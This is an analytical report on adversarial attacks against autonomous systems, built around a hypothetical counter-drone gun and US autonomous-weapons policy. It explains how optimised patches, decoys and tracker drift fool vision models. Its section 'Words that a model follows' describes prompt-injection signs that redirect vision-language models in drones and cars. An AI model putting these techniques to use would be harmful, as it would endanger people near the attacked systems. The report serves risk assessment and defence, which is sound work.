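# Adversarial inputs to deployed autonomous systems and how they enter the assessment of unintended engagements and loss of control

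## What an adversarial input is and what the assessment must decide

An adversarial input is anything an opponent presents to a deployed machine-learning model to make it err in the opponent's favour. It can be a pattern painted on a vehicle, a false radio signal, an object built to pass for something else, or a doctored data feed. Adversarial inputs matter most for autonomous systems, which act on a model's output without waiting for a person to approve each step. Cars, civil drones and weapons can all work this way. Of these, weapons are the ones with official rules that specify which outcomes to avoid.

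Opponents can attack an autonomous system in two broad ways. Environmental manipulation changes the scene or the signals around the system and needs no access to its computers. A cyberattack gains unauthorised access to the system's software, data, communication links or supply chain. Before a military fields a weapon, an assessor has to find out which of these attacks are possible, test the system against them and judge how well its defences work. The remaining risk goes into estimates of two outcomes: unintended engagements, roughly the use of force against the wrong target, and loss of effective control. Someone must then decide whether the estimated risks are acceptable.

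### One engagement, from sensor to gun

In this hypothetical example, a military base has a gun on a mast beside its runway to shoot down small hostile drones. All the figures are invented. The gun is operator-supervised, meaning that it selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A radar finds small flying objects out to 3 km. A camera turns towards each one, and an image-recognition model scores it as drone, helicopter, bird or other. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to a coded signal from the gun. In an ordinary month, 600 friendly drone flights and 60 crewed helicopter movements take place within range, and the gun must not fire on any of these aircraft.

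A hostile drone approaches at 20 metres per second. The radar opens a track at 3 km, and 100 seconds later the drone crosses the 1 km line. The decision logic, which is ordinary code and not a learned model, then checks whether the object is inside 1 km and inbound, whether the model's score for "drone" exceeds 0.9, and whether two seconds have passed without a valid friendly reply. If all three conditions hold, a six-second countdown appears on the operator's screen, during which the drone covers 120 metres. The gun fires when the countdown ends unless the operator presses stop.

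An opponent can act at every stage. They can change what reaches the sensors, for example by dazzling a camera with light or sending a radio signal that the radar registers as an echo. They can also target the model by presenting an object that the software misclassifies, even though a person could identify it from the same image.

The decision logic has no learned part to attack, but its rules have gaps. A friendly drone and a hostile one may be the same commercial product, so the camera cannot tell them apart and the system has to rely on the coded reply. Anyone who blocks that reply exposes the friendly drone to fire, even though the model still correctly classifies it as a "drone". Testing only the model would not reveal this problem.

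The next element is the operator, who sees the same track that the decision logic used and may have sat through forty false alarms that week. The last is the weapon, which receives the stop command over a link. Someone with access to that link can delay or block the command.

How the base runs the gun matters as much as how the manufacturer built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission cycle alone but reportedly wait for an operator's final decision. If the gun also waited for approval, an opponent who wanted it to fire on a helicopter would have to get the operator to press a button. The way the base runs it, the opponent only has to keep the operator from intervening for six seconds.

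### Why an opponent differs from bad weather

Every classifier makes mistakes. Some occur on cases much like its training data. Others are caused by fog, glare or a dirty lens, and others build up through drift, the slow change of the world away from the training data, as when a new drone comes on the market. Unlike these causes, an opponent has an interest in which aircraft the gun misjudges and chooses the case accordingly.

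The difference shows up in the mathematics. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$, $y$ for the true label, and $D$ for the ordinary run of inputs. The ordinary error rate is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

With an opponent present, the quantity of interest becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

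where $A(x)$ is the set of inputs that the opponent could arrange in place of $x$ while the true label stays the same. One bad input anywhere in $A(x)$ turns the inner term from 0 to 1. This is a ceiling, since a real opponent still has to find that input and deliver it. But it explains how a model with excellent average accuracy can fail nearly every time against someone who is trying.

In an example with invented numbers, the gun starts a countdown on a friendly aircraft once in 3,000 passes under ordinary conditions. At 660 friendly passes a month, that is 0.22 false countdowns a month, or one every four to five months, and an alert operator stops most of them. Then an opponent finds a trick that starts such a countdown in three attempts out of ten. This rate per attempt is 900 times the ordinary one, and nobody could have calculated it from the ordinary rate. The opponent can also wait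 to use the trick until a full helicopter is landing while the operators are changing shift.

Backup sensors have the same problem, because an opponent can dazzle the camera and jam the radio at the same moment. If the camera misleads once in 100 passes and the friendly-identification signal drops out once in 100, an engineer may multiply the two rates and expect both faults together once in 10,000. That calculation assumes the faults have unrelated causes, so it doesn't apply when an opponent causes both.

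The boundary between adversarial and other inputs is not perfectly sharp. An opponent who waits for fog did not create it, but it still seems right to count his flight as adversarial, because the assessor needs to know how often the gun fails when an opponent chooses the weather. The share of foggy days in the year does not answer that. After an incident, the cause may be hard to establish, since a missing transponder reply looks much the same whether the reason was a flat battery or a jammer. The cause does not change the harm done, but it matters a good deal for a forecast, because an opponent may repeat jamming that has worked, whereas flat batteries do not become more frequent after one leads to the loss of a helicopter.

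### What the directive counts as a failure

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the governing American policy, uses the word "failure" for the results of all these causes. The document, usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real) and decoys (objects made to be mistaken for something else). A successful attack is therefore a failure of the weapon in the same sense as a software bug, and a manufacturer cannot exclude it because an enemy caused it. The definition also covers perceived loss, so it is a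 failure if an opponent convinces the crew that a working gun is faulty and they switch it off.

The definition ends with a passage that was not in the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Under this passage, minimising the probability and consequences of failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is sensible, since a gun that never fires protects nobody. But the directive contains no figure for an acceptable level, so the assessor has no pass mark. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

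The definition of an unintended engagement changed as well. In 2012 it was force "resulting in damage" to persons or objects that human operators did not intend as targets. The 2023 definition covers any use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target, whether or not it causes damage. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage. If the gun fires a burst at a helicopter and misses, that is an unintended engagement under the 2023 definition, but it is debatable whether the 2012 definition covers it. An assessor who logs only hits will therefore undercount unintended engagements under the 2023 definition.

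If the gun shoots down a balloon dressed up as a drone, it has used force against an object that nobody meant to target. On a literal reading, that counts as an unintended engagement, even if the only consequences are spent ammunition and falling rounds. If a hostile drone gets past because the model labelled it a bird, the gun has failed, but there has been no unintended engagement. The log needs separate columns for balloons, helicopters and missed drones, because a single total would be useless to the commander.

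The test standard also changed between the versions. Both require weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", to which the Department of Defense added "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" in 2023. It also added a duty to make weapons that incorporate AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing and training had to "ensure" proper functioning in 2012, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. Human Rights Watch (2023), comparing the two texts, also noted that "will" had replaced "shall", the word that marks a legal obligation. The 2023 version is more specific about the threat but sets a lower standard of assurance, which is defensible because no finite set of tests can ensure that a weapon will function properly against an opponent who adapts.

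These definitions may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Gallego's letter to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check whether a newer text has replaced it. By law the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change.

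### From lost control to interference, and a wider definition

The treatment of control changed more than anything else that bears on adversarial inputs. In 2012, the Department of Defense listed a second danger alongside unintended engagements, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The corresponding phrase in 2023 is "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

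Interference is broader in one respect, because it includes attacks that do not take control of the weapon, such as jamming the gun's friendly-identification signal. A contractor could have argued that the 2012 phrase did not cover such an attack, but could hardly argue that now. The new phrase is narrower in another respect, because it requires an outsider. Several passages of the 2012 text, including those on design and testing, refer to "loss of control of the system" without mentioning unauthorised parties, so they could cover a weapon that its own crew cannot stop because of a fault. The 2012 text also required that semi-autonomous weapons (those that engage only targets an operator has selected) on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets by themselves after losing communications. The matching 2023 paragraph has no such condition.

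According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core of the directive remained unchanged. The general definition of failure still covers malfunctions, and one of the ethical principles in the 2023 text calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Still, an assessor who looked only for hijacking, or only for interference, would miss part of the problem.

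A wider working definition of loss of effective control is more useful. It is the state in which the responsible people can no longer direct, restrict or stop the system in time, whether because an outsider commands it or because it acts on a false picture. No version of the directive contains this definition, but most of the argument for it comes from the Department of Defense. The department's glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators can do this only if they act in time and know that there is something to stop. The White House memorandum also supports the wider definition. It defines controllability as combining the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes with the ability to take corrective action, and an operator who is monitoring a false picture has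 lost the ability to monitor the system.

In this report, "control" means that the people involved had the capacity to stop the system at that moment. They need not have been operating it by hand. American policy requires human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon. The definition also doesn't depend on what doctrine permits. Just Security fairly criticizes people for using "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, since some of these terms concern technical capacity and others policy.

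Four events at the base show how the two outcomes relate.

- The model labels a helicopter as a drone, the operator recognises the helicopter on the live video and presses stop. Neither outcome has occurred.
- The same thing happens, but the operator is looking at his phone. The gun fires. That is an unintended engagement, and control was there for the taking.
- An intruder has altered the operator's display so that the helicopter appears as a drone with no friendly reply, and the gun fires. Both outcomes have occurred.
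- An attacker cuts the stop link, and the gun then correctly shoots down a hostile drone. Control was lost, and nobody was harmed who should not have been.

Neither outcome contains the other, so an assessor needs an estimate for each.

Under the wider definition, a wrong label alone does not qualify as long as the operator has a truthful view and time to use it, as in the phone case. This answers the objection that the definition would cover every misclassification. A stronger objection is that the definition relies on a judgement that the operator "could not have known", which is open to dispute, especially when careers depend on it, whereas a hijacking usually leaves evidence in the logs. The assessor can reduce this problem by recording takeovers, broken stop links and false pictures separately. Some vagueness will remain, but the wider definition is still worth using because operators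 may increasingly supervise actions they did not initiate. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If people do move from initiating actions to monitoring them, however, their control will depend mainly on whether the picture they see is accurate.

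### Writing a threat model

A threat model turns an untestable worry, such as "an adversary could spoof the sensors", into something testable by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, when they can act, and what resources they have. In the notation above, it fixes the set $A(x)$. Two catalogues help an assessor avoid gaps.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, distinguishes three goals for attacks on models that classify or predict. An attack on integrity produces a wrong output of the attacker's choosing, such as a helicopter scored as a drone. An attack on availability degrades the system until it is useless. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model, which does the base no immediate harm but makes the next attack easier. The taxonomy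 also separates attacks by stage. Evasion happens after deployment, through the inputs, while poisoning happens earlier, through the training data or the model itself. An attacker can combine the two by poisoning a model so that it misbehaves only when later shown a trigger.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and internal parameters, and can calculate which change to an input would do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

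Even if a military gun is a black box to an opponent, he can watch its barrel turn through binoculars and learn a little from every cheap drone he flies along the fence. He can also build a substitute from commercial parts and use it to develop an attack that may also work on the real gun. If he obtains a gun of the same type, every other gun of that type becomes a white box. A cautious assessor therefore tests first with full knowledge of the system and assumes that secrecy only delays an attack.

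An attack on the model is untargeted if any wrong label will do, $f(x')\neq y$, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong label $t$, so that $f(x')=t$. An opponent who wants his drone to get past the gun can settle for "helicopter", "bird" or "other", or even for a correct "drone" with a score of 0.89. An opponent who wants the gun to fire on a helicopter needs the label "drone", a score above 0.9 and silence from the helicopter's transponder, all at once. Other things being equal, it is therefore much easier to make the gun let a hostile drone through than to make it fire on a helicopter. Friendly drones are the exception, because they already get the label that the attacker needs.

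The other catalogue is ATLAS, kept by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. NIST's catalogue classifies attacks, while ATLAS describes the stages of an attacker's campaign. It groups techniques by the purposes they serve, which it calls tactics, and includes case studies. In an attack on the gun, the opponent might first watch the base from a public road (reconnaissance) and buy similar equipment (resource development). He might then test his idea on a substitute model (attack staging) and finally place an object in front of the camera. ATLAS lists access to the physical environment as a form of access to the model, and the opponent at the fence has that access. The sequence is useful because every step before the last gives the base a chance to notice something.

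Both catalogues centre on machine learning and largely leave out plain radio jamming and operator fatigue. The directive's own list of causes fills much of that gap because it includes jamming, decoys and faulty human-machine interaction, so the assessor should work through that list as well as both catalogues.

Timing and cost are the entries people most often leave blank. An attack that needs an hour of undisturbed work beside a parked helicopter is harder to carry out than one that works at the first attempt from a moving car. Cost helps determine whether an attack is "realistic and practicable", in the directive's words. Every system fails against an opponent with unlimited money, so assessors who assume such an opponent cannot distinguish a good gun from a bad one.

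There is now an administrative reason to write all this down. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. When commanders face the same threat, offices must reuse test results and protective measures that another service has already cleared. No one can establish that two bases face the same threat unless both have recorded what theirs is.

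### The gun's entry points

| Entry point | What the opponent wants | Knowledge and access | Timing and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the camera | Hostile drone scores below 0.9, or helicopter scores as drone | Line of sight; for the helicopter, access to it or its surroundings | Seconds during a flight; low for the drone, higher for the helicopter |
| Radar | False tracks, or a real track lost among them | Radio range; details of the radar's signal | Minutes; moderate to high |
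| Friendly-identification signal | Block a reply so that the gun fires on a friendly drone, or imitate one so that a hostile drone passes | Radio range; blocking needs the frequency, imitation needs the code | Seconds; low to block, high to imitate |
| Gun's computers, display and stop link | Change the rules, falsify the operator's picture or delay the stop command | Base network, a maintenance laptop or an insider | Weeks of preparation, effect at a chosen moment; high |
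| Training data and software updates | A model with a hidden weakness | Supplier's data or update channel | Months ahead; high |
| Operator's attention | Warnings that the crew has learned to ignore, or too many countdowns at once | Cheap drones or balloons; no inside knowledge | Days to weeks; low |

A table of this kind lists the routes an adversarial input can take, and it becomes a threat model once it also identifies who would use them and why. For the gun, two opponents account for most cases.

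The first is a small group outside the fence that wants the gun to fire on one of the base's own aircraft and would prefer to have it filmed. It has perhaps $50,000 and no inside knowledge, but it can watch the barrel turn. It can fly commercial drones, transmit from a parked van, and try on as many evenings as it likes until someone catches it. It can attack the camera, the friendly-identification signal and the operator's attention.

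The other opponent is a foreign intelligence service that wants one hostile drone to get through on one day. It has a copy of the model, a contact at the software supplier, a year to prepare and several million dollars. All six rows are open to it. It needs surprise, so it will probably not touch the gun before that day, and the base's incident records will therefore contain no trace of it.

Personnel vetting is meant to deal with an operator who turns the gun on his own side, so the table leaves him out. The written threat model should state that exclusion, or a later reader may take the missing row to mean that somebody examined the danger and found none.

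## Altered objects and scenes

The cheapest way to attack the gun is to change the scene in front of its camera. The small group outside the fence needs only something the image-recognition model will score wrongly, such as a pattern computed pixel by pixel or an old-fashioned dummy.

### Why a printed pattern can change the output

An image-recognition model uses the brightness values of an image's pixels to compute a score for each label, then picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until the scores are right for the training images. It doesn't make the model rely on the features a person would use, such as rotors or a tail, so some patterns that mean nothing to a person can change a score greatly.

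The effect is easiest to follow in a toy model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight $w_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.01 and a shift in each pixel of 2% of the brightness range, the score rises by 2. That can be enough to change the label, although no pixel looks noticeably different. For small changes, real networks behave much like weighted sums. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, takes the place of the weights.

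An opponent at the fence cannot adjust every pixel in the gun's camera. He controls only part of the scene, so he has to make a large change in a small area. An adversarial patch is a pattern, printed or shown on a screen, that does this job. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S,\;v\sim V}\Big[L\big(s(g(x,\delta,v)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

- $\delta$ is the pattern, $P$ is the set of patterns that a printer can reproduce and that fit the chosen surface, and $\delta^{*}$ is the best of them.
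- $x$ is an image of a scene, drawn from a collection $S$ of scenes in which the attacker may need the pattern to work.
- $v$ stands for the viewing conditions (distance, angle and light), drawn from the range $V$ that the attacker expects.
- $g(x,\delta,v)$ is the image that the camera would record with the pattern in place under those conditions.
- $s(\cdot)$ gives the model's scores for that image, and $t$ is the output the attacker wants.
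- $L$ is the loss, a number that shrinks as the scores move towards $t$.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over scenes and viewing conditions, and $\arg\min$ picks the pattern with the lowest average. In its simplest form, $g$ pastes the pattern over part of the image:

$$g(x,\delta,v)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta_v$$

Here $\delta_v$ is the pattern as it appears under conditions $v$, the mask $m$ is 1 on the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the attacker needs only a wrong label, not a specific one, the attacker maximises the loss on the true label $y$ instead.

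The averaging matters because a pattern computed for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, optimised patterns for umbrellas while varying the camera angle by up to 5 degrees and the umbrella's rotation by up to 20 degrees in either direction, along with brightness, contrast and colour. The range $V$ is always the attacker's guess, however, and outside it the pattern may do nothing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, relied less on the average. Their procedure repeatedly looks for the background and navigation signals that most weaken the current pattern, within set bounds, and then improves the pattern against them:

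$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{c\in C}\ L\big(s(g(x,\delta,c)),\,t\big)$$

where $c$ is a change to the surroundings and $C$ is the set of changes allowed. This suits an attack that has to keep working for minutes, since a pattern with a good average can still fail at one bad corner.

Both versions fall short of the upper limit given earlier for an attacked model. That limit assumes the opponent can choose the worst input separately for each scene. Someone who prints a pattern must choose one in advance for every scene he will meet, so his success rate can only be equal or lower. To estimate the risk from patches, an assessor needs the success rate for a fixed pattern.

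An attacker needs the model itself or a substitute to compute a gradient. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, 2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Their small classifier labelled 73% of clean test images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge cut that to 8%, and one who had to build a substitute without the training data or the model's design still cut it to 18%. The images were tiny, though, and the attacker could alter every pixel digitally. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the data set was so uniform that any substitute would resemble the original. Secrecy gives much more protection when the attacker uses a printed pattern against an unknown commercial model.

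### What the attacker can make the model do

Attacks on vision systems can hide an object, create a false one, change an object's class, or make a tracker drift off its target. These attacks use much the same mathematics with a different $t$ and $L$, but they lead to different accidents.

Hiding an object from a weapon's detector usually causes only a missed target. But some other weapons might be designed to hold fire when they detect people near the target. If such a weapon failed to detect those people because they had been hidden, it would not hold fire, and the result would be an unintended engagement.

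A false object can draw fire directly. A picture of a drone on a drifting balloon might do so at the base, but the same picture on a billboard would not, because the radar must also detect something airborne, inbound and within 1 km.

An attack can make a classifier label a drone as a helicopter or a helicopter as a drone. When someone reports an attack success rate, an assessor should first ask how often helicopters were labeled as drones. Many published rates count any wrong label as a success, so they provide little evidence of how often a harmless object is classified as a target.

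The last effect, and the easiest to overlook, is on the tracker, the software that follows one object from frame to frame by drawing a box around it. An attack can shrink the box or move it off the object while the label stays correct and the score stays high. If the gun aims at the box, it may miss or fire at whatever the box has moved onto. This can happen during the countdown, after the decision logic has finished its checks, and a log that records only labels would not show the error.

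### From road signs to moving targets

Researchers began with stationary objects. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists physical attacks on image classifiers from 2018, including work on road signs in which an altered surface led a model to misread a stop sign. The best-known object from that year is a 3D-printed turtle with a patterned shell, which a vision model classified as a rifle. The camera may see a solid object from many angles, so the pattern has to work from many angles too, and the averaging over views in the formula above comes from this work. The error is also in the dangerous direction for a weapon, because the model labelled a harmless object as a threat.

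These early models belonged to the researchers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The team, which had no access to the car's model, altered speed-limit signs and tried to keep the changes hard for a person to notice. They reported that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

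Later work moved on to systems that act on what they detect, so each error changes the next image. One example is a drone that follows a person. It draws a box around the person and flies to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats this as the person walking away, and the drone moves closer. Xie and colleagues exploited this with an umbrella whose pattern made the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the fabric.

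The geometry predicts how far the drone will come. An object of length $s$ at distance $d$ spans $Fs/d$ pixels, where $F$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. A drone that starts at distance $d_0$ from a person of height $s_h$ therefore holds the box at $Fs_h/d_0$. Under attack, the box covers only a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's length $s_u$, and the drone advances until the two sizes match:

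$$\frac{F\,r\,s_u}{d}=\frac{F\,s_h}{d_0}\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

If the umbrella is 60% as long as the person is tall and the box shrinks to half the umbrella's length, a drone that started 12 metres away settles at 3.6 metres.

An ordinary patch stops drawing the drone closer at some point because the tracking box stays locked onto one area of the pattern. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised some umbrella patterns over a simulated approach, so that the box would lock onto smaller and smaller details as the drone came nearer. Against tracking models whose internals they knew, these umbrellas brought the drone to within half a metre in every run, while umbrellas made without that step never did. For safety and ease of measurement, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size. The runs began between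 6 and 12 metres from the umbrella, so the half-metre result is more informative than the 100% success reported for getting within 9 metres, which includes runs that started within that distance.

Sun and colleagues designed an attack on a vehicle's whole route, in which the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of his own vehicle. He prepares five patterns in advance, each of which biases the following car's steering towards one angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear camera measures how the victim responds, and software switches to whichever pattern best corrects its course. The attacker does not need to know the planned route. The screen goes blank at red lights so that the victim stops normally.

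In simulation, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes for each of two driving models. Routes with three intersections were harder than routes with one, and the attack succeeded on 10 of 13 of them for both models. Some of the failures were due to simulator crashes, and some to traffic lights and narrow roads that separated the two vehicles. On a single route repeated under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in three, twice because heavy rain blurred the pattern and once because a low sun reflected off the attacker's car and changed the colours. The patterns also partly worked on models the attacker had not used. On four routes, patterns computed for one version of a driving model led two other versions at least 79% of the way.

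In the much more modest physical test, a small indoor car programmed to drive straight followed another car with a phone on its back displaying the patterns. In one room, the "left" pattern turned the steering by 20.5 degrees on average and the "right" pattern by 13.1 degrees the other way, against 1.4 degrees with no pattern. This is good evidence that a displayed image can steer a real camera-driven car. Routes were hijacked only in the simulator, so the physical test provides no evidence that anyone could take a full-sized car across a city.

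The study still matters to weapons assessors because the simulated vehicle drove so normally under attack. It braked hard less often than in ordinary driving on the same routes, ran no red lights, and committed only two traffic violations, both missed second stops at stop signs. An outsider chose its destination without breaking into any computer, and an alarm triggered by erratic movement would not have gone off.

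### Words that a model follows

A large vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Some experimental robots choose their next action by giving such a model a written instruction from the manufacturer and a picture from the camera. The model can't reliably keep the two apart, so words in the picture can act as further instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this weakness with a sign.

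A sign's effect can depend on its appearance as well as its wording. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, a driving system faced pedestrians on a crossing and a sign reading "Proceed", and it correctly chose to stop. When the same word appeared in different colours, it chose to drive on. The researchers therefore searched over wording and appearance together for one sign that would produce the attacker's output $t$ in as many images as possible. A second language model proposed short commands and used each reply to work out which ones were effective. An optimiser then sampled combinations of command and colour, kept the most successful, and drew its next samples from near them.

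They tested the signs on three tasks. A drone in an emergency had to pick an empty rooftop over a crowded one, a search drone had to find a particular police car among others, and a car had to brake for pedestrians. An attack succeeded if the model chose the crowded roof, picked the wrong car, or kept driving. The table gives the success rates against OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 on images that were not used to design the signs.

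| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Braking for pedestrians | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving images, so adding the sign raised its rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on new images to its better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model is not automatically safer. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may be better or worse at ignoring stray text. In tests with printed signs and a small robot car, the team reports success rates above 87%.

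The attacker's knowledge matters differently here than it does with umbrellas. The attacker needs no gradient, only the ability to query the model and a fair idea of the manufacturer's written instruction. Anyone can rent a commercial model and practise on it in private, so a robot maker that builds on such a model gives up most of the protection that secrecy offers.

The gun's classifier has four labels and cannot interpret text, so it would process a banner reading "friendly aircraft" as just another visual pattern. If the base replaced the classifier with a vision-language model to get written descriptions of each track, the meaning of the banner's words could affect the output. This upgrade would add a new type of attack to the threat model, even if the new model made fewer mistakes in normal operation.

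### Decoys, camouflage and tyres

Armies painted vehicles and built dummy tanks long before machine learning. Both practices can work on software for the same reason they work on people, and neither requires gradients or any knowledge of the model. In an operator-supervised system, decoys have one advantage over patches, because a balloon that passes for a drone may fool the operator as well. A patterned helicopter still looks like a helicopter on the operator's video, so the operator has a chance to press stop.

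The video tests by Xie and colleagues give some evidence on how plain imitation compares with optimisation. As a baseline, they put an ordinary photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. On a demanding frame-by-frame measure, the photograph scored an average of 36.0% across four tracking models, and the optimised pattern scored 53.6%. The photograph did slightly better against one of the four models, but its success depended more on the circumstances. With a different person in a different place, its score fell to 12.6%, while the optimised pattern still scored 34.0%. An opponent who knows exactly what the system will be tracking can therefore have moderate success with a printed photograph.

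Altering objects can also disrupt detection in radar images. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that returns a radar pulse strongly towards its source. Zhang and colleagues simulated one-foot-wide reflectors in radar images of military vehicles, which a moving sensor produces by combining many echoes. The detection model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100 when each vehicle had a reflector on it, but did not change when reflectors were scattered at random. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. Reflectors also create bright spots that draw a human analyst's attention, so the tactic may hurt the side using it more than it helps.

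According to the same report, large numbers of decoys could produce false detections that take up the time of the people who check them, until the defender starts to ignore the AI system. The RAND team tested only hiding and left decoys for future work, so its reassuring results do not cover them. The team does note a drawback for the deceiver, since every decoy the defender recognises becomes a training example.

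The most often mentioned case is tyres on Russian aircraft. Satellite photographs from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels air base. Their purpose is conjecture. Crews may have hoped to shield the aircraft from small explosive drones, or to break up the outline so that a missile comparing its camera view with a stored picture of a bomber would find no match. The second explanation is plausible, since a model trained on bare wings may not recognise covered ones. Confirming it would require a trial of the same weapon against aircraft with and without tyres, and no such result seems to be public. Even if the tyres do work this way, their main effect is to make the weapon miss its target, and its developers could retrain the model with a few satellite images.

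In the most worrying arrangement at the base, an opponent flies an ordinary drone between the gun and a landing helicopter. The drone meets every condition for firing, so the gun fires as designed, and rounds that miss carry on towards the helicopter. If they hit it, that is unacceptable collateral damage and so an unintended engagement. This case belongs in the same part of the threat model as adversarial inputs because the opponent caused it by arranging the scene. It is not strictly an adversarial input, since the model made no error, and for the same reason no improvement to the classifier would prevent it.

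### How much survives outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. They attached patches to a Jeep, drove it around a remote desert property while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet, and ran three detection models on the footage. To favour the attacker, they computed the patches with full knowledge of the models. Added digitally to images, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches disrupted detection at low altitude, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

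The RAND team estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against military aircraft observing from their usual heights. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers who published them had picked the best examples. It thinks an opponent who wants to hide something often has cheaper and more effective methods that involve no machine learning.

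Time works against hiding as well. Suppose that a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, Zhang and colleagues calculated, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to build a track. Applied to the gun, a hostile drone takes 50 seconds to fly from the 1 km line to the mast, which is 1,500 frames. If $p$ is the chance of staying hidden in one frame and $n$ is the number of frames, the chance of staying hidden throughout is

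$$p^{\,n}=0.99^{1500}\approx 0.0000003$$

Like the RAND figure, this is based on the assumption that success in one frame doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. In practice, neighbouring frames share the same light and angle, so a pattern that works tends to keep working for a while. The true chance is between that tiny number and 99%, and it can only be found by testing with moving objects.

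The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants a false detection. If a single frame above 0.9 is enough to start the countdown, a pattern that makes a helicopter score as a drone in one frame in a hundred will succeed within a few seconds on average. A designer can require the frames to agree for a second before the countdown starts, which makes a false engagement much less likely and a missed drone somewhat more likely.

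Commercial sign-recognition systems have features that academic models lack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, describes the first large-scale measurement of published attacks on these commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not carry over to others, and overall success was much lower than the earlier literature would suggest. The paper identifies one likely cause as spatial memorisation, a common design in which the system remembers signs by location. This should make it harder to hide a sign, because one good view of it along the approach may be enough. It does not offer the same protection against a false sign, which the system might need to detect only once.

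Results like these support the objection as far as it concerns averages. An attack success rate from a research model is a poor forecast for a product with a different model, a memory and other sensors. The results do not show that products are safe, because an attack that rarely works on average can still work every time on one product, and an opponent can buy several products to find that one.

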